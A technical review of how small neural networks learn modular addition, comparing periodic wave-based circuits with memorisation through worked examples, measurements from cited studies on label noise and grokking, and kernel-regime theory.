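A network that uses sine instead of ReLU can add modulo p with two hidden units. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, give the first unit the weight 2πn/p for each number n, so it outputs sin(2π(a + b)/p). The second unit has an extra π/4 in each weight, so the two inputs add π/2 to its sum and it outputs cos(2π(a + b)/p). The output weights for q are sin(2πq/p) and cos(2πq/p), which makes the logit cos(2π(a + b − q)/p).

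This network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so at p = 97 it has only 388 weights, and it gets every entry right. But it has a single frequency, and its margin is 1 − cos(2π/97), or about 0.002. Larger output weights would widen the margin but also increase the parameter norm, so it is more useful to compare margins at a fixed norm.

According to McCracken and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues proved that among networks with one hidden layer of squaring units, a solution like Gromov's, with units at every frequency, has the largest margin.

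Take a squaring unit with arbitrary weights u(n), v(m) and w(q), and ask how far it raises the right answer above the average answer, averaged over the whole table. The square contains u(n)², v(m)² and 2u(n)v(m). The first two terms depend on one input each. Since the right answers in any row or column run through every q once, these terms favour no answer on average, and only the product matters. Now write u, v and w as sums of waves. Waves of different frequencies average out to zero. If all three contain the same frequency, with heights U, V and W, it contributes

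½ UVW cos(φ1 + φ2 − φ3).

This is largest when φ1 + φ2 = φ3, which is Gromov's condition. The formula also explains why a unit should use only one frequency. If it spreads its weights evenly over two frequencies without changing their norm, each height shrinks by a factor of √2. Each product UVW then shrinks by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to only 71% of the original.

The average doesn't depend on the unit's frequency. But the margin depends on the closest wrong answer, and with a single frequency that answer's logit is almost as high as the right one's. Using all frequencies equally gives every wrong answer the same logit, as in the example modulo 5, so none is closer to the right answer than the average.

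Morwani and colleagues' result doesn't directly apply to ordinary training because, as He and colleagues point out, it uses an unusual norm. Weight decay acts on the ordinary parameter norm, which favours a few large units over many small ones, since doubling the weights of one squaring unit multiplies its output by 8 but the sum of their squares by only 4. The proof instead uses the sum of the cubes of the units' norms, which removes this advantage. The calculation above also averages over the whole table, whereas a network in training sees only part of it.

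### Does training find Gromov's weights?

Gromov compared these weights with those of trained networks and reported a close match. The trained weights were periodic with both plain gradient descent and AdamW, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight and includes weight decay. The quantity φ1 + φ2 − φ3 was close to zero in most units, especially with AdamW. But other frequencies remained in the trained weights, and the phases were not independent of one another. The dependence between phases helped the trained networks reach perfect accuracy at a smaller width than random phases allow.

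Mohamadi and colleagues studied the same architecture and disagreed with Gromov's claim that gradient descent finds this solution, writing in a footnote that "this did not seem to be the case in our experience". The footnote contains no measurements, so it is unclear whether they saw no waves, or waves with the wrong phases or uneven heights. They also added a small penalty on the largest weight during training, which Gromov did not, and a different penalty can lead to different weights.

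Later measurements mostly support Gromov's main claims. He and colleagues trained networks with 512 ReLU units on the complete table for addition modulo 23, using the same input weights for both numbers. Each unit's weights followed a single cosine almost exactly. All 11 frequencies were present, with evenly spread phases and similar amplitudes. The output phase was twice the input phase, which is Gromov's condition when φ1 = φ2. However, training on the whole table is a favourable case, because there are no unseen entries on which a memorising solution could fail.

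He and colleagues also showed why a derivation for squaring units applies to ReLU networks. When they replaced ReLU after training with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, it fell to about 4%, which is chance level. ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, and the ½x term cancels across units whose phases are evenly spread. The ½|x| term, like squaring, gives the same output for a sum and its negative.

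*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* provides a harder test, with networks of 256 ReLU units trained on 30% of the table modulo 97 under strong weight decay. In the network that generalised, 212 units were clearly periodic, and switching off all the others lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the periodic units, the output phase matched φ1 + φ2 with a correlation of 0.9993. The input weights formed near-square waves rather than cosines, with values close to +0.45 or −0.45 and intermediate values only where the sign changed.

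So Gromov's exact solution, in which all frequencies have equal amplitude and the phases are random and independent, is too specific to describe most trained networks. The more basic pattern, in which each unit has one frequency and its phases satisfy φ1 + φ2 = φ3, appears in all three sets of measurements on two-layer networks.

The square shape does no harm. The same paper built ReLU networks with random phases from scratch, using either cosines or square waves for the input weights and cosines for the output weights:

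| Hidden units | Accuracy with cosine inputs | Accuracy with square-wave inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100.00% |

The paper leaves open whether the square waves come from ReLU, the strong weight decay or both. How training limits the weights may matter. A square wave of height 1 contains a cosine of height 4/π, or about 1.27, plus weaker waves at higher odd multiples of its frequency. If training limits the largest weight, a square wave carries the strongest signal. If it limits the sum of squares, a pure cosine is better, because a square wave with the same sum of squares contains a cosine only 0.9 times as high. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a proof that AdamW with weight decay, if it converges, settles where no further improvement is possible under a cap on the largest weight. That would favour square waves,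 but at this strength of weight decay the cap would be 1, and the trained input weights stayed well below it.

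## How can one tell which solution a network holds, and can it hold both?

Held-out accuracy, the obvious test, can fail to reveal a generalising circuit because it depends only on which logit is highest. All the circuits in a network add to the same logits, so a circuit that computes the sum can be present without changing the prediction.

Suppose that, at some unseen entry, a wave circuit puts the right answer's score 3 above every other answer's, while answers stored for the same row add 4 to the score of one wrong answer. The network gets the entry wrong. If the stored contribution shrinks to 2, the network gets it right, although the wave circuit hasn't changed. If most unseen entries are in a similar position, this shrinkage makes held-out accuracy jump from near zero to near 100%, perhaps long after the network learned the rule.

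*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports an extreme case, in which Anand Swaroop trained his ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 with up to 30% of the training answers wrong. After training, he reduced each hidden unit to four numbers: its strongest frequency and the phases of its three waves at that frequency. He then rebuilt the unit from these numbers alone, using square waves for the input weights and a cosine for the output weights.

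| Wrong training answers | Held-out accuracy as trained | Held-out accuracy after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

The networks in the last row look like memorisers if judged by held-out accuracy, which is worse than guessing (1.03%), but their weights contain nearly everything that addition requires. Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights to check that the procedure doesn't supply the answer by itself.

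The rebuilding helps the rule by giving every unit's waves the same height, so weak waves count as much as strong ones. It therefore tests whether the phases fit together, but not whether the waves are strong enough to affect the original network's predictions.

### Keeping or removing the key frequencies

Nanda and colleagues devised two measures that do not change the strength of the waves, and applied them to their transformer for addition modulo 113, which ends up using five key frequencies. At any stage of training, the logit of a candidate answer has one value for each pair (a, b), forming a 113-by-113 table. Fourier analysis rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 terms: a constant, waves in a or b alone, and products such as cos(wa) sin(wb).

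Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the constant and the 20 products that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the wave circuit alone.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training entries after removing only the key frequencies. Removing them disables the wave circuit but should hardly affect stored answers, which should be spread over many frequencies.

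In the main run, these losses divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training entries, and in this experiment each epoch is a single step of gradient descent.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
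| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

At first, excluded loss fell together with training loss, so the network was fitting its training entries without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, during circuit formation, excluded loss rose while training loss stayed flat, so the network was relying more and more on the key frequencies to fit the same entries. Held-out loss dropped only during cleanup, when the network lost its stored answers. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to weight decay.

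Runs from four other random starts went through the same three phases. Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times.

A run without weight decay never generalised. Its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no wave circuit formed. At epoch 9,000, both this run and the main run would have failed a test on unseen entries, although only the main run was using waves.

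Both measures depend on hindsight, because the researchers took the key frequencies from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes this as typical, with researchers first working out the final mechanism and then looking for it at earlier stages. Part of the problem is easy to avoid, since Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar curves without a list of key frequencies by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest value.

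But even this version assumes that the network uses waves. For a different kind of table, someone must first work out what the generalising circuit computes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) did this for other group operations, adapted both losses, and found the same three phases, with some overlap.

### How periodic is each hidden unit?

A third measure looks at the weights of one hidden unit at a time. Gromov borrowed it from physics, where it measures how localised a state is, and it has kept its name there, the inverse participation ratio. Take a unit's p weights u(0), ..., u(p − 1) for one of the input numbers. The strength of frequency k in these weights is

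E_k = (Σ u(n) cos(2πkn/p))² + (Σ u(n) sin(2πkn/p))²,

where both sums run over n. The ratio is then

(E₁² + E₂² + ...) / (E₁ + E₂ + ...)².

It equals 1 if all the strength is at one frequency, and 1/m if m frequencies share the strength equally. Modulo 7 there are three frequencies, which is enough to compare a periodic set of weights with a scattered one:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
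| Periodic weights, cos(2πn/7) | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Scattered weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

For the periodic weights, E₁ = 12.25 and the other two strengths are zero, so the ratio is 12.25² / 12.25² = 1. For the scattered weights, all three strengths equal 7, and the ratio is

(49 + 49 + 49) / 21² = 147/441 = 1/3.

With 48 frequencies, as at p = 97, an even spread gives 1/48, or about 0.02, so the two cases are much further apart.

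This calculation counts k and p − k as one frequency. Counting them separately would halve both ratios. The single count agrees with *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which gives the exact wave solution a ratio of 1.

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) average the ratio over each unit's three sets of weights, two for the inputs and one for the output. They then average over all units to get a figure for the whole network. In Gromov's experiments, this figure began to grow much faster at about the time held-out accuracy started to rise.

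No single value of the ratio separates memorising from generalising. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared a network that learned modular addition after a long delay with one that learned it steadily, and found average ratios of 0.43 and 0.53 respectively. The square waves that Swaroop found in ReLU networks would have a ratio of only about 2/3 even if they were perfectly regular, because some of their strength lies at higher multiples of the main frequency.

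Dropout also weakens the link between waves and accuracy. Some of Nanda and colleagues' transformers trained with dropout reached about 99.6% held-out accuracy, although the wave formula explained only 71–74% of the variation in their logits. A low score on a wave measure therefore does not prove that a network memorises.

### Training on wrong answers

Wrong training labels provide a more direct test. If the training set labels 3 + 3 as 50, a network that outputs 50 must have stored that answer, while one that outputs 6 is almost certainly using the rule. The two circuits favour different answers on each mislabelled entry, so the prediction shows which one is stronger there.

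Doshi and colleagues applied this idea to Gromov's network, using 500 squaring units and training on addition modulo 97 with squared error. In their main example, they trained on half the table (about 4,700 entries) and gave 35% of these entries (about 1,650) random labels. Training accuracy measures how often predictions match the training labels, including the wrong ones, so a network that gave the correct sum for every entry would score about 65%.

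They call it inversion when held-out accuracy exceeds training accuracy, and they sort trained networks into phases by both figures. With 35% of labels wrong, the limits are:

| Phase | Held-out accuracy | Training accuracy | Answers at wrongly labelled entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | mostly the wrong label |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70% to 90% | sometimes the wrong label, sometimes the true sum |
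| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% | the true sum |
| Memorisation | below 90% | at least 90% | mostly the wrong label |
| Forgetting or confusion | below 90% | below 90% | neither reliably |

Without regularisation, the network in the main example was in the coexistence phase. It reproduced the wrong labels and got nearly all unseen entries right. A weight decay of 5 produced partial inversion, and 15 produced full inversion, in which the network gave the true sums for entries whose training labels were wrong. Under this regularisation, the network first fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and later dropped the wrong ones, so training accuracy fell from about 100% to 65%.

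At a weight decay of 20, the network went through the same stages and then also lost the ability to compute the sums, because its weights shrank towards zero. Very strong dropout caused confusion by leaving too few active units to fit all the labels. The network memorised without generalising when the training set was very small or contained too many wrong labels.

The accuracy cutoffs are conventions. A network with 89% held-out accuracy would count as memorising, even though it must compute most of the table correctly.

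The periodicity of the hidden units changed with the phase. In the coexistence phase, the units formed two distinct groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. Under partial inversion, the distribution shifted upwards, and under full inversion the low-ratio group almost disappeared.

Doshi and colleagues tested what each group does by deleting units one at a time from the network in the coexistence phase. Deleting the least periodic units first steadily lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on unseen entries and correctly labelled training entries stayed high. Deleting the most periodic units first lowered accuracy on unseen entries, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels.

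Removing the most periodic units from a network under partial inversion increased the number of wrong labels it reproduced, so the network had stored more of them than was evident from its predictions. Similarly, Swaroop's networks contained a rule that wasn't evident from their predictions.

The logits are consistent with this. At the wrongly labelled entries that Doshi and colleagues plotted, the logits peaked at two answers, the wrong label and the true sum. The wrong label had the higher logit under coexistence, and the two were similar under partial inversion. Under full inversion, the true sum had a much higher logit, but a smaller peak remained at the wrong label.

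With little or no weight decay, the less periodic units (for which "memorising units" is too simple a name) help to cancel the unwanted waves that Gromov's squaring units produce, as well as memorising. Removing them can therefore increase the loss on unseen entries even while accuracy stays the same.

Counting units is also not enough to tell which solution a network holds. Doshi and colleagues tried batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's output across a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned factor. The less periodic units remained in these networks, even under full inversion, but their factors were small, so they contributed little to the logits.

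How easily the two solutions coexist depends on the set-up. With cross-entropy instead of squared error, or with ReLU instead of squaring units, Doshi and colleagues needed more regularisation before their networks generalised. Wang and colleagues found no coexistence without weight decay in networks with 2,000 GELU units (a smooth variant of ReLU) and cross-entropy. They trained on 80% of the table modulo 113, with a tenth of the training labels random:

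| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | fits all training labels, 0% on unseen entries |
| 0.0001 | close to 100% on correct labels, random labels and unseen entries |
| 0.0005 | generalises and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | fails to learn |

### When four labels in five are wrong

Liu and Lu made the conflict more severe, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Their two-layer networks trained on half of the modulo-113 table, so at 80% only about 1,280 training entries, a tenth of the whole table, had correct labels. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20% of the table with no wrong labels, though Liu and Lu trained for 200,000 epochs.

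The trained networks did poorly on held-out entries under such heavy noise, but the copy that kept only each unit's strongest frequency reached nearly perfect accuracy on them. Liu and Lu chose that frequency from the output weights and kept the same one in both sets of input weights, leaving amplitudes and phases unchanged.

Even when each unit has a single frequency, the network can produce sums only if the phases also satisfy φ1 + φ2 = φ3. Otherwise, the useful waves from different units cancel. The filtering does not enforce this condition, but Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately satisfied it, with larger deviations at higher noise levels. For subtraction, they found the corresponding relation φ1 − φ2 = φ3.

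A wide network can give the right answer even if its phases tend only weakly towards the correct values. If Gromov's squaring units have phase errors δ, each unit contributes on average ½ cos δ to the right answer, while the unwanted waves of N units add up to about √N. In a network of 4,097 units where cos δ averages only 0.2, the useful waves add up to about 410 and the unwanted ones to about 64. A network can therefore reach near-perfect accuracy after filtering without each unit containing a precise piece of the rule.

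Liu and Lu found similar evidence by changing the hidden units' function after training. They replaced ReLU with squaring, or with a mirrored ReLU that keeps negative sums and discards positive ones. Held-out accuracy stayed the same or improved, while the networks reproduced fewer wrong labels. The waves work with any of these functions, but recalling the stored labels depends on the one used in training.

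The separation is only approximate. ReLU is nonlinear, so the outputs of this copy and the copy with the remaining frequencies do not add up to the original network's output. The filter is also less effective on Liu and Lu's transformer, where it raised held-out accuracy only from 76.8% to 87.8%.

### Which labels does the network fit first?

Liu and Lu observed that, at the very start of training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly before accuracy on the right ones, though one might expect a network to fit the consistent labels first. This happened with several training methods and at all network sizes shown, and the gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong.

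Wang and colleagues attribute this to answers that repeat within a row or column. In a complete table modulo 113 with a tenth of the labels random, a randomly labelled entry shares its answer with an average of about two other entries in its row and column, compared with about 0.2 for a correctly labelled entry. Liu and Lu instead attribute it to the gradients, because the right and wrong labels pull the weights in partly conflicting directions, but the smaller group of wrong labels makes more progress per example.

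Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, but those figures are weak evidence. With 5% of the labels wrong, accuracy after one epoch was 10.87% on the wrong labels and 2.86% on the right ones. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a network that gets 97% of its answers wrong will match about 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance, without having stored any of them. In the second epoch, accuracy on the right labels rose to 46.29%, while accuracy on the wrong ones fell to 6.47%, close to the 6% that the same calculation predicts.

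Networks can also generalise before they memorise. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on four-digit addition with some wrong sums. By step 4,000, the models gave the true sum for nearly all the wrongly labelled examples, although their training labels had never shown the true sums for those examples. The models memorised the wrong sums only afterwards. Liu and Lu themselves expect the early lead of wrong labels to shrink or vanish when each step uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set, because the push towards a particular wrong label then changes from step to step.

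### Accuracy against width

Liu and Lu varied the number of hidden units from 17 to 4,097. As width increased, the error on unseen entries rose to a peak near the width at which the network could just fit all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and then fell. This pattern, usually called double descent, appeared with 40%, 50% and 60% of the table in the training set and with three training methods.

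At widths below the peak, networks often gave the true sum for wrongly labelled training entries, because they could not store all the wrong labels. Well above the peak, they could store the wrong labels and still get many unseen entries right. Stronger weight decay moved the peak to larger widths. With squaring or GELU units, held-out accuracy levelled off as width increased.

Filtering the frequencies of the squaring networks raised accuracy above this ceiling. So the weights of these networks also contained more of the rule than their held-out accuracy showed.

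### Can the two circuits be separated unit by unit?

Doshi and colleagues removed many of the less periodic units without reducing the network's accuracy on the sums, which suggests that the memorising and generalising circuits use separate units. Liu and Lu tested this by ranking the units and keeping however many of the top-ranked ones gave the best accuracy on a separate set of unseen entries.

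They ranked units by the inverse participation ratio and by neuron strength, a measure of their own. To calculate a unit's neuron strength, they took its largest weight for each of the two input numbers, added these weights, applied ReLU, and multiplied the result by the unit's largest output weight. This estimates the most the unit could add to a logit, without assuming periodic weights.

On addition, ranking units by inverse participation ratio and by neuron strength gave similar orders and worked about equally well. Selecting units by either ranking raised held-out accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong, but much less than filtering did. On multiplication, where the weights that implement the rule need not be periodic in the usual order of the numbers, selecting units by neuron strength noticeably raised accuracy, but selecting them by inverse participation ratio did not.

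In wide enough networks, the units that Liu and Lu selected for generalising did not overlap with a minimal set that could reproduce the wrong labels. But when they kept only the generalising units and then filtered their frequencies, accuracy stayed well below that of the whole network after filtering, so the discarded units must have contained part of the rule.

This is consistent with the deletion experiments. Doshi and colleagues started with a network that already got nearly all unseen entries right, so they could show that the periodic units were sufficient, but not that the other units held nothing useful. Liu and Lu's networks had many more wrong labels to store, and fewer of their units were strongly periodic. When no group of units contains enough of the rule by itself, the weak periodic patterns in the remaining units matter.

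### What counts as a memorising network?

The hand-built lookup network is a memorising solution in the strict sense. Nanda and colleagues' run without weight decay is also one, as far as excluded loss can show. Swaroop's networks with 0.4% held-out accuracy are not memorising solutions in this sense, even though they fail on almost every unseen entry.

High held-out accuracy does not prove that a network's solution is purely generalising, because a network in the coexistence phase also stores more than a thousand wrong labels. It is therefore more accurate to describe trained networks in terms of a memorising and a generalising circuit, and to measure how much each adds to the logits. The balance can differ between entries. Under partial inversion, the same network reproduces the wrong label at one entry and restores the true sum at another.

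## Why does training often reach a memorising solution first?

Random starting weights contain every frequency in roughly equal strength, so the waves that compute a sum have not yet formed. A wide network can fit its training entries before they form, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit. At this stage, called the kernel regime or lazy training, the hidden units respond to the inputs almost as they did at the start. The hidden units themselves change in a later stage, called feature learning or the rich regime.

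### A linear model on random features

While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the logit f for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + Σ_j (w_j − w₀_j) g_j(x),

where g_j(x) is the derivative of the logit with respect to weight j at the start of training. These derivatives are the network's features. In Gromov's network, for example, the derivative with respect to an output weight is the squared value of the hidden unit behind it. Training in the kernel regime changes only how much each feature counts, so the network behaves like a linear model.

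A step that raises a logit at a training entry x′ also raises it at every other input x, in proportion to

K(x, x′) = Σ_j g_j(x) g_j(x′).

This function is the kernel K. After training, the change in a logit at x is a weighted sum of K(x, x_i) over the training entries x_i.

Mohamadi and colleagues calculated the output weights' contribution to the kernel in Gromov's network. If the first-layer weights start as independent normal random numbers with variance 1, each hidden unit adds an average of 12 for two identical input pairs, 6 for pairs that share one number in the same position, and 4 for pairs that match in neither position. The pairs (3, 4) and (2, 5) have the same sum, but each hidden unit adds an average of only 4, the same as for (3, 4) and (2, 6), whose sums differ. If the output weights also start at random around zero, the average contribution of the first-layer weights also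 depends only on these matches.

The value 12 is the sum of 4 for any two pairs, 2 for a shared first number, 2 for a shared second number, and an extra 4 for an identical pair. Only the extra 4 can store a single entry, and it contributes nothing at unseen pairs. Each logit at an unseen pair is therefore a constant plus one amount for the pair's row and one for its column.

The fifteen visible entries of the earlier table modulo 5 show the result. Suppose the logits start at zero, and the kernel model fits a target of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. It reproduces all fifteen entries exactly. At the unseen pair (1, 3), it gives these logits:

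| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in row 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Visible in column 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Logit | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.13 | −0.09 |

The right answer, 4, has the lowest logit because it is the only answer missing from both the row and the column. The same happens at all ten held-out entries, so the model gets none of them right. This pattern fits trained networks that score below chance while they memorise.

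Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that the kernel model of a sufficiently wide network can fit any training answers. Their lower limit on the width N comes from counting weights. Fitting exact targets for all p logits at n entries means matching np numbers with 3pN weights, so N must be at least n/3. A network can need fewer units if it only has to give the right answer the highest logit.

### A limit for every symmetric kernel

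The calculation above averages over random weights in one architecture. The main theorem covers any kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the training data, though it may be random, and whose outputs are weighted sums of the values K(x, x_i). It requires only that the method treat all symbols alike, so that renaming the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers in the training data only renames the predictions in the same way. Networks like Gromov's satisfy this condition if their inputs are one-hot and their starting weights are drawn independently from a single distribution, whether they are trained with gradient descent or with Adam, on which AdamW is based.

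The theorem has two versions. In the classification version, the network receives a pair and scores the p answers, so there are p² examples. In the regression version, it receives a triple (a, b, c) and should output p if a + b = c modulo p and 0 otherwise, so there are p³ examples. In both, Mohamadi and colleagues bound the population squared loss, the squared error averaged over all examples, including those not used in training. Unless the training set contains at least a constant fraction of the examples, the method's expected loss is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

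A more explicit form in their appendix shows how severe the limit is. With a training fraction α, the expected loss, as a share of the zero model's loss, is at least

1 − 1/p − α e^(2/(p−1)).

At p = 97, a symmetric kernel method must train on about 48% of the table before this floor on its loss drops to one half. At α = 0.3 the floor is 0.683. A lookup table that stores the training answers, and scores every possible answer 1/97 on the remaining entries, has a loss of 0.693, so no symmetric kernel method can do much better than a lookup table by this measure of loss.

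The proof combines symmetry with a dimension count. In the classification version, each training pair supplies p functions, one for each logit, so n pairs supply np. The method determines these functions without using any answers, and it can output only combinations of them.

Renaming the symbols in the addition table produces 17,280 different tables when p = 5. Because the method treats all symbols alike, its expected loss on addition equals its average loss over all the renamed tables. The same np functions must therefore approximate all of these tables.

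Each table can be written as a list of p³ zeros and ones, with one entry for each combination of a pair and a candidate answer. The lists have a common part because every answer is right for 1/p of the pairs, and this part gives the 1/p in the bound. Apart from this, the lists are spread so evenly over the p³-dimensional space that one dimension captures, on average, at most e^(2/(p−1))/p³ of their squared length. Multiplying by np dimensions gives the last term, α e^(2/(p−1)).

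A model can have a large squared loss and still predict every answer correctly. For example, if it gives every right answer a logit of 0.02 and every wrong answer 0.01, its loss is almost the same as that of a model that always outputs zero. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy, but do not prove it.

### What changes when the features can move

Symmetry alone does not prevent generalisation, because gradient descent on the full network treats all symbols alike in the same sense, and the full network can still generalise. If someone renames the numbers in the addition table, the network can learn waves over the renamed order just as easily.

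The full network, by contrast, forms its features during training, using the answers. A kernel that equals 1 when two input pairs have the same sum and 0 otherwise would generalise at once, because each training example would give the answer for every unseen pair with the same sum. But choosing that kernel in advance requires knowing the operation.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) supports this explanation with kernel machines, which are not neural networks. Its recursive feature machines repeatedly fit a kernel model and use the model's gradients to choose new features. They learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, with sharp jumps in performance. For addition, the learned feature matrices contained circulant blocks, where each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Such a block stays the same when its row and column positions shift by the same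 amount, a regularity that waves share.

Mohamadi and colleagues complete their argument by showing that networks outside the kernel regime need less data. They consider networks that fit the training data while keeping the largest weight small. For regression, the network needs at least 8p hidden units, and its largest weight must be within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For classification, the width must be proportional to p, and the margin must be large relative to the largest weight. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the required shares are:

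| Task | Examples at p = 97 | Share needed | Share at p = 97 | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 912,673 triples | 1/p | 1.0% | 9,409 |
| Classification | 9,409 pairs | p^(−1/3) | 21.8% | about 2,050 |

These figures are not predictions for p = 97. The classification theorem bounds the error rate by roughly √(p^(5/3)/n). Even with a constant of 1 and no logarithms, the bound would allow a 47% error rate when the network was trained on the whole table. The log³ n in the regression bound makes it larger than the zero model's loss even with every triple in the training set.

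The bounds are more informative about how the amount of training data needed grows with p. A symmetric kernel method always needs a fixed share of the table, whereas the share p^(−1/3) falls to 10% near p = 1,000 and to 1% near p = 1,000,000. In their classification experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs, which would be 44% of the table at p = 97.

### Starting weights and output scale

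To see when the features change, Mohamadi and colleagues tracked how far the kernel was from its starting value during training. The kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed by orders of magnitude more. This happened in two-layer networks on both tasks and in a one-layer transformer.

The kernel's late change is harder to interpret than its early stability, because part of the change could come from growing weights. Doubling all the weights in Gromov's network multiplies the kernel by 16 without making any hidden unit more periodic. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) examines the kernel's structure instead of its overall change. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on modular addition, waves that matched the task continued to emerge in the kernel after training accuracy had levelled off.

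If the kernel regime causes the early memorising, shortening it should also shorten the delay before generalisation. Small starting weights shorten the regime because they must grow a great deal before the network can fit anything, and that growth changes the features. Mohamadi and colleagues found that reducing the starting weights could completely close the gap between training and held-out accuracy, but both then rose more slowly. *Grokking vs. Learning* reports that modular addition passed smoothly from steady learning to delayed generalisation as the starting weights were made larger, with the boundary at a multiplier of about 0.4.

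Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, separated this effect from the parameter norm by multiplying the network's output by a constant M. With a large M, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the training answers, so the features hardly change. They also subtracted the network's initial output and divided the learning rate by M², so that the outputs initially changed at the same speed for every M.

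Increasing M lengthened the delay and reducing M removed it, although the starting weights had the same norm throughout. The effect also appeared in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, which showed no delay at M = 0.15. The transformer result is harder to interpret because, as *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) points out, changing M and the learning rate together does not produce comparable updates in optimisers that adapt their step sizes.

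Kumar and colleagues expect generalisation to be delayed when the initial features suit the task poorly, the network starts in the kernel regime, and the training set is of intermediate size. The set must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but small enough that training and held-out loss don't fall together. For this reason, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* uses only 20% of the table modulo 97 for training, noting that networks generalise without the usual delay when trained on more of it.

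A large training fraction does not always prevent the delay. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on 90% of the table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network still generalised late, while its parameter norm rose. The theorem on symmetric kernels gives no useful bound for this run, because its floor is below zero at α = 0.9 and p = 23. The row-and-column argument still applies to an idealised kernel, which cannot compute the answer at an unseen pair, whatever the training fraction.

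### How long the kernel regime can last

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, work out the timing for large starting weights and small weight decay. They multiply a fixed set of starting weights by a large number s. Weight decay of strength λ then shrinks the weights to about s e^(−λt) times that fixed set after time t, while their relative sizes barely change.

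In many networks, multiplying every weight by a factor multiplies the output by a power L of that factor (L = 3 in Gromov's network). The output therefore contains the factor (s e^(−λt))^L. While this factor is large, minute changes in the relative sizes of the weights are enough to fit the training data. It falls to about 1 at

t = (1/λ) log s,

and from then on the network can keep fitting the data only by changing its features. For two-class problems, Lyu and colleagues proved that the network acts as the kernel classifier with the largest margin until shortly before this time. Shortly afterwards, it reaches weights that meet the first-order conditions for the largest margin of the network itself. The closer s is to infinity, the sharper the switch is relative to the time before it.

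By this formula, each tenfold increase in s adds about 2.3/λ to the wait. The theorem assumes smooth networks whose initial output is zero, which excludes ReLU networks, but Lyu and colleagues saw the wait change in the predicted direction in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units. They trained it on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. It had fitted its training entries by 1,000,000 steps, and its held-out accuracy jumped after about ten times as many steps. Raising s from 1 to 100 or reducing the weight decay delayed the jump.

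They determined exactly what the network outputs in both stages for another table, ordinary multiplication without a modulus. The entry for (i, j) is ij/97², and training uses 5% of the 97 × 97 entries. Their model builds the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices as large as the table itself and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. They proved that in the kernel regime, this model reproduces the training entries and their mirror images and outputs 0 everywhere else, so here training itself produces a lookup table. In the experiment, the model fitted the training entries after about 10 steps, but the loss on the others dropped only after about 1,000,000.

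The kernel solution can be the better one. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task that suited the network's initial features, and the network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test examples early on. Much later, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the accuracy of random guessing between two classes. They called this misgrokking. Early training therefore doesn't always favour memorising, and a network memorises a modular table first because its initial features suit that table badly.

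### Structure that forms before accuracy rises

The simplest form of the kernel account implies that a network contains no useful waves until it has fitted its training entries. Several experiments contradict this. Swaroop, for example, recovered nearly all of the generalising solution from weights at the memorising stage.

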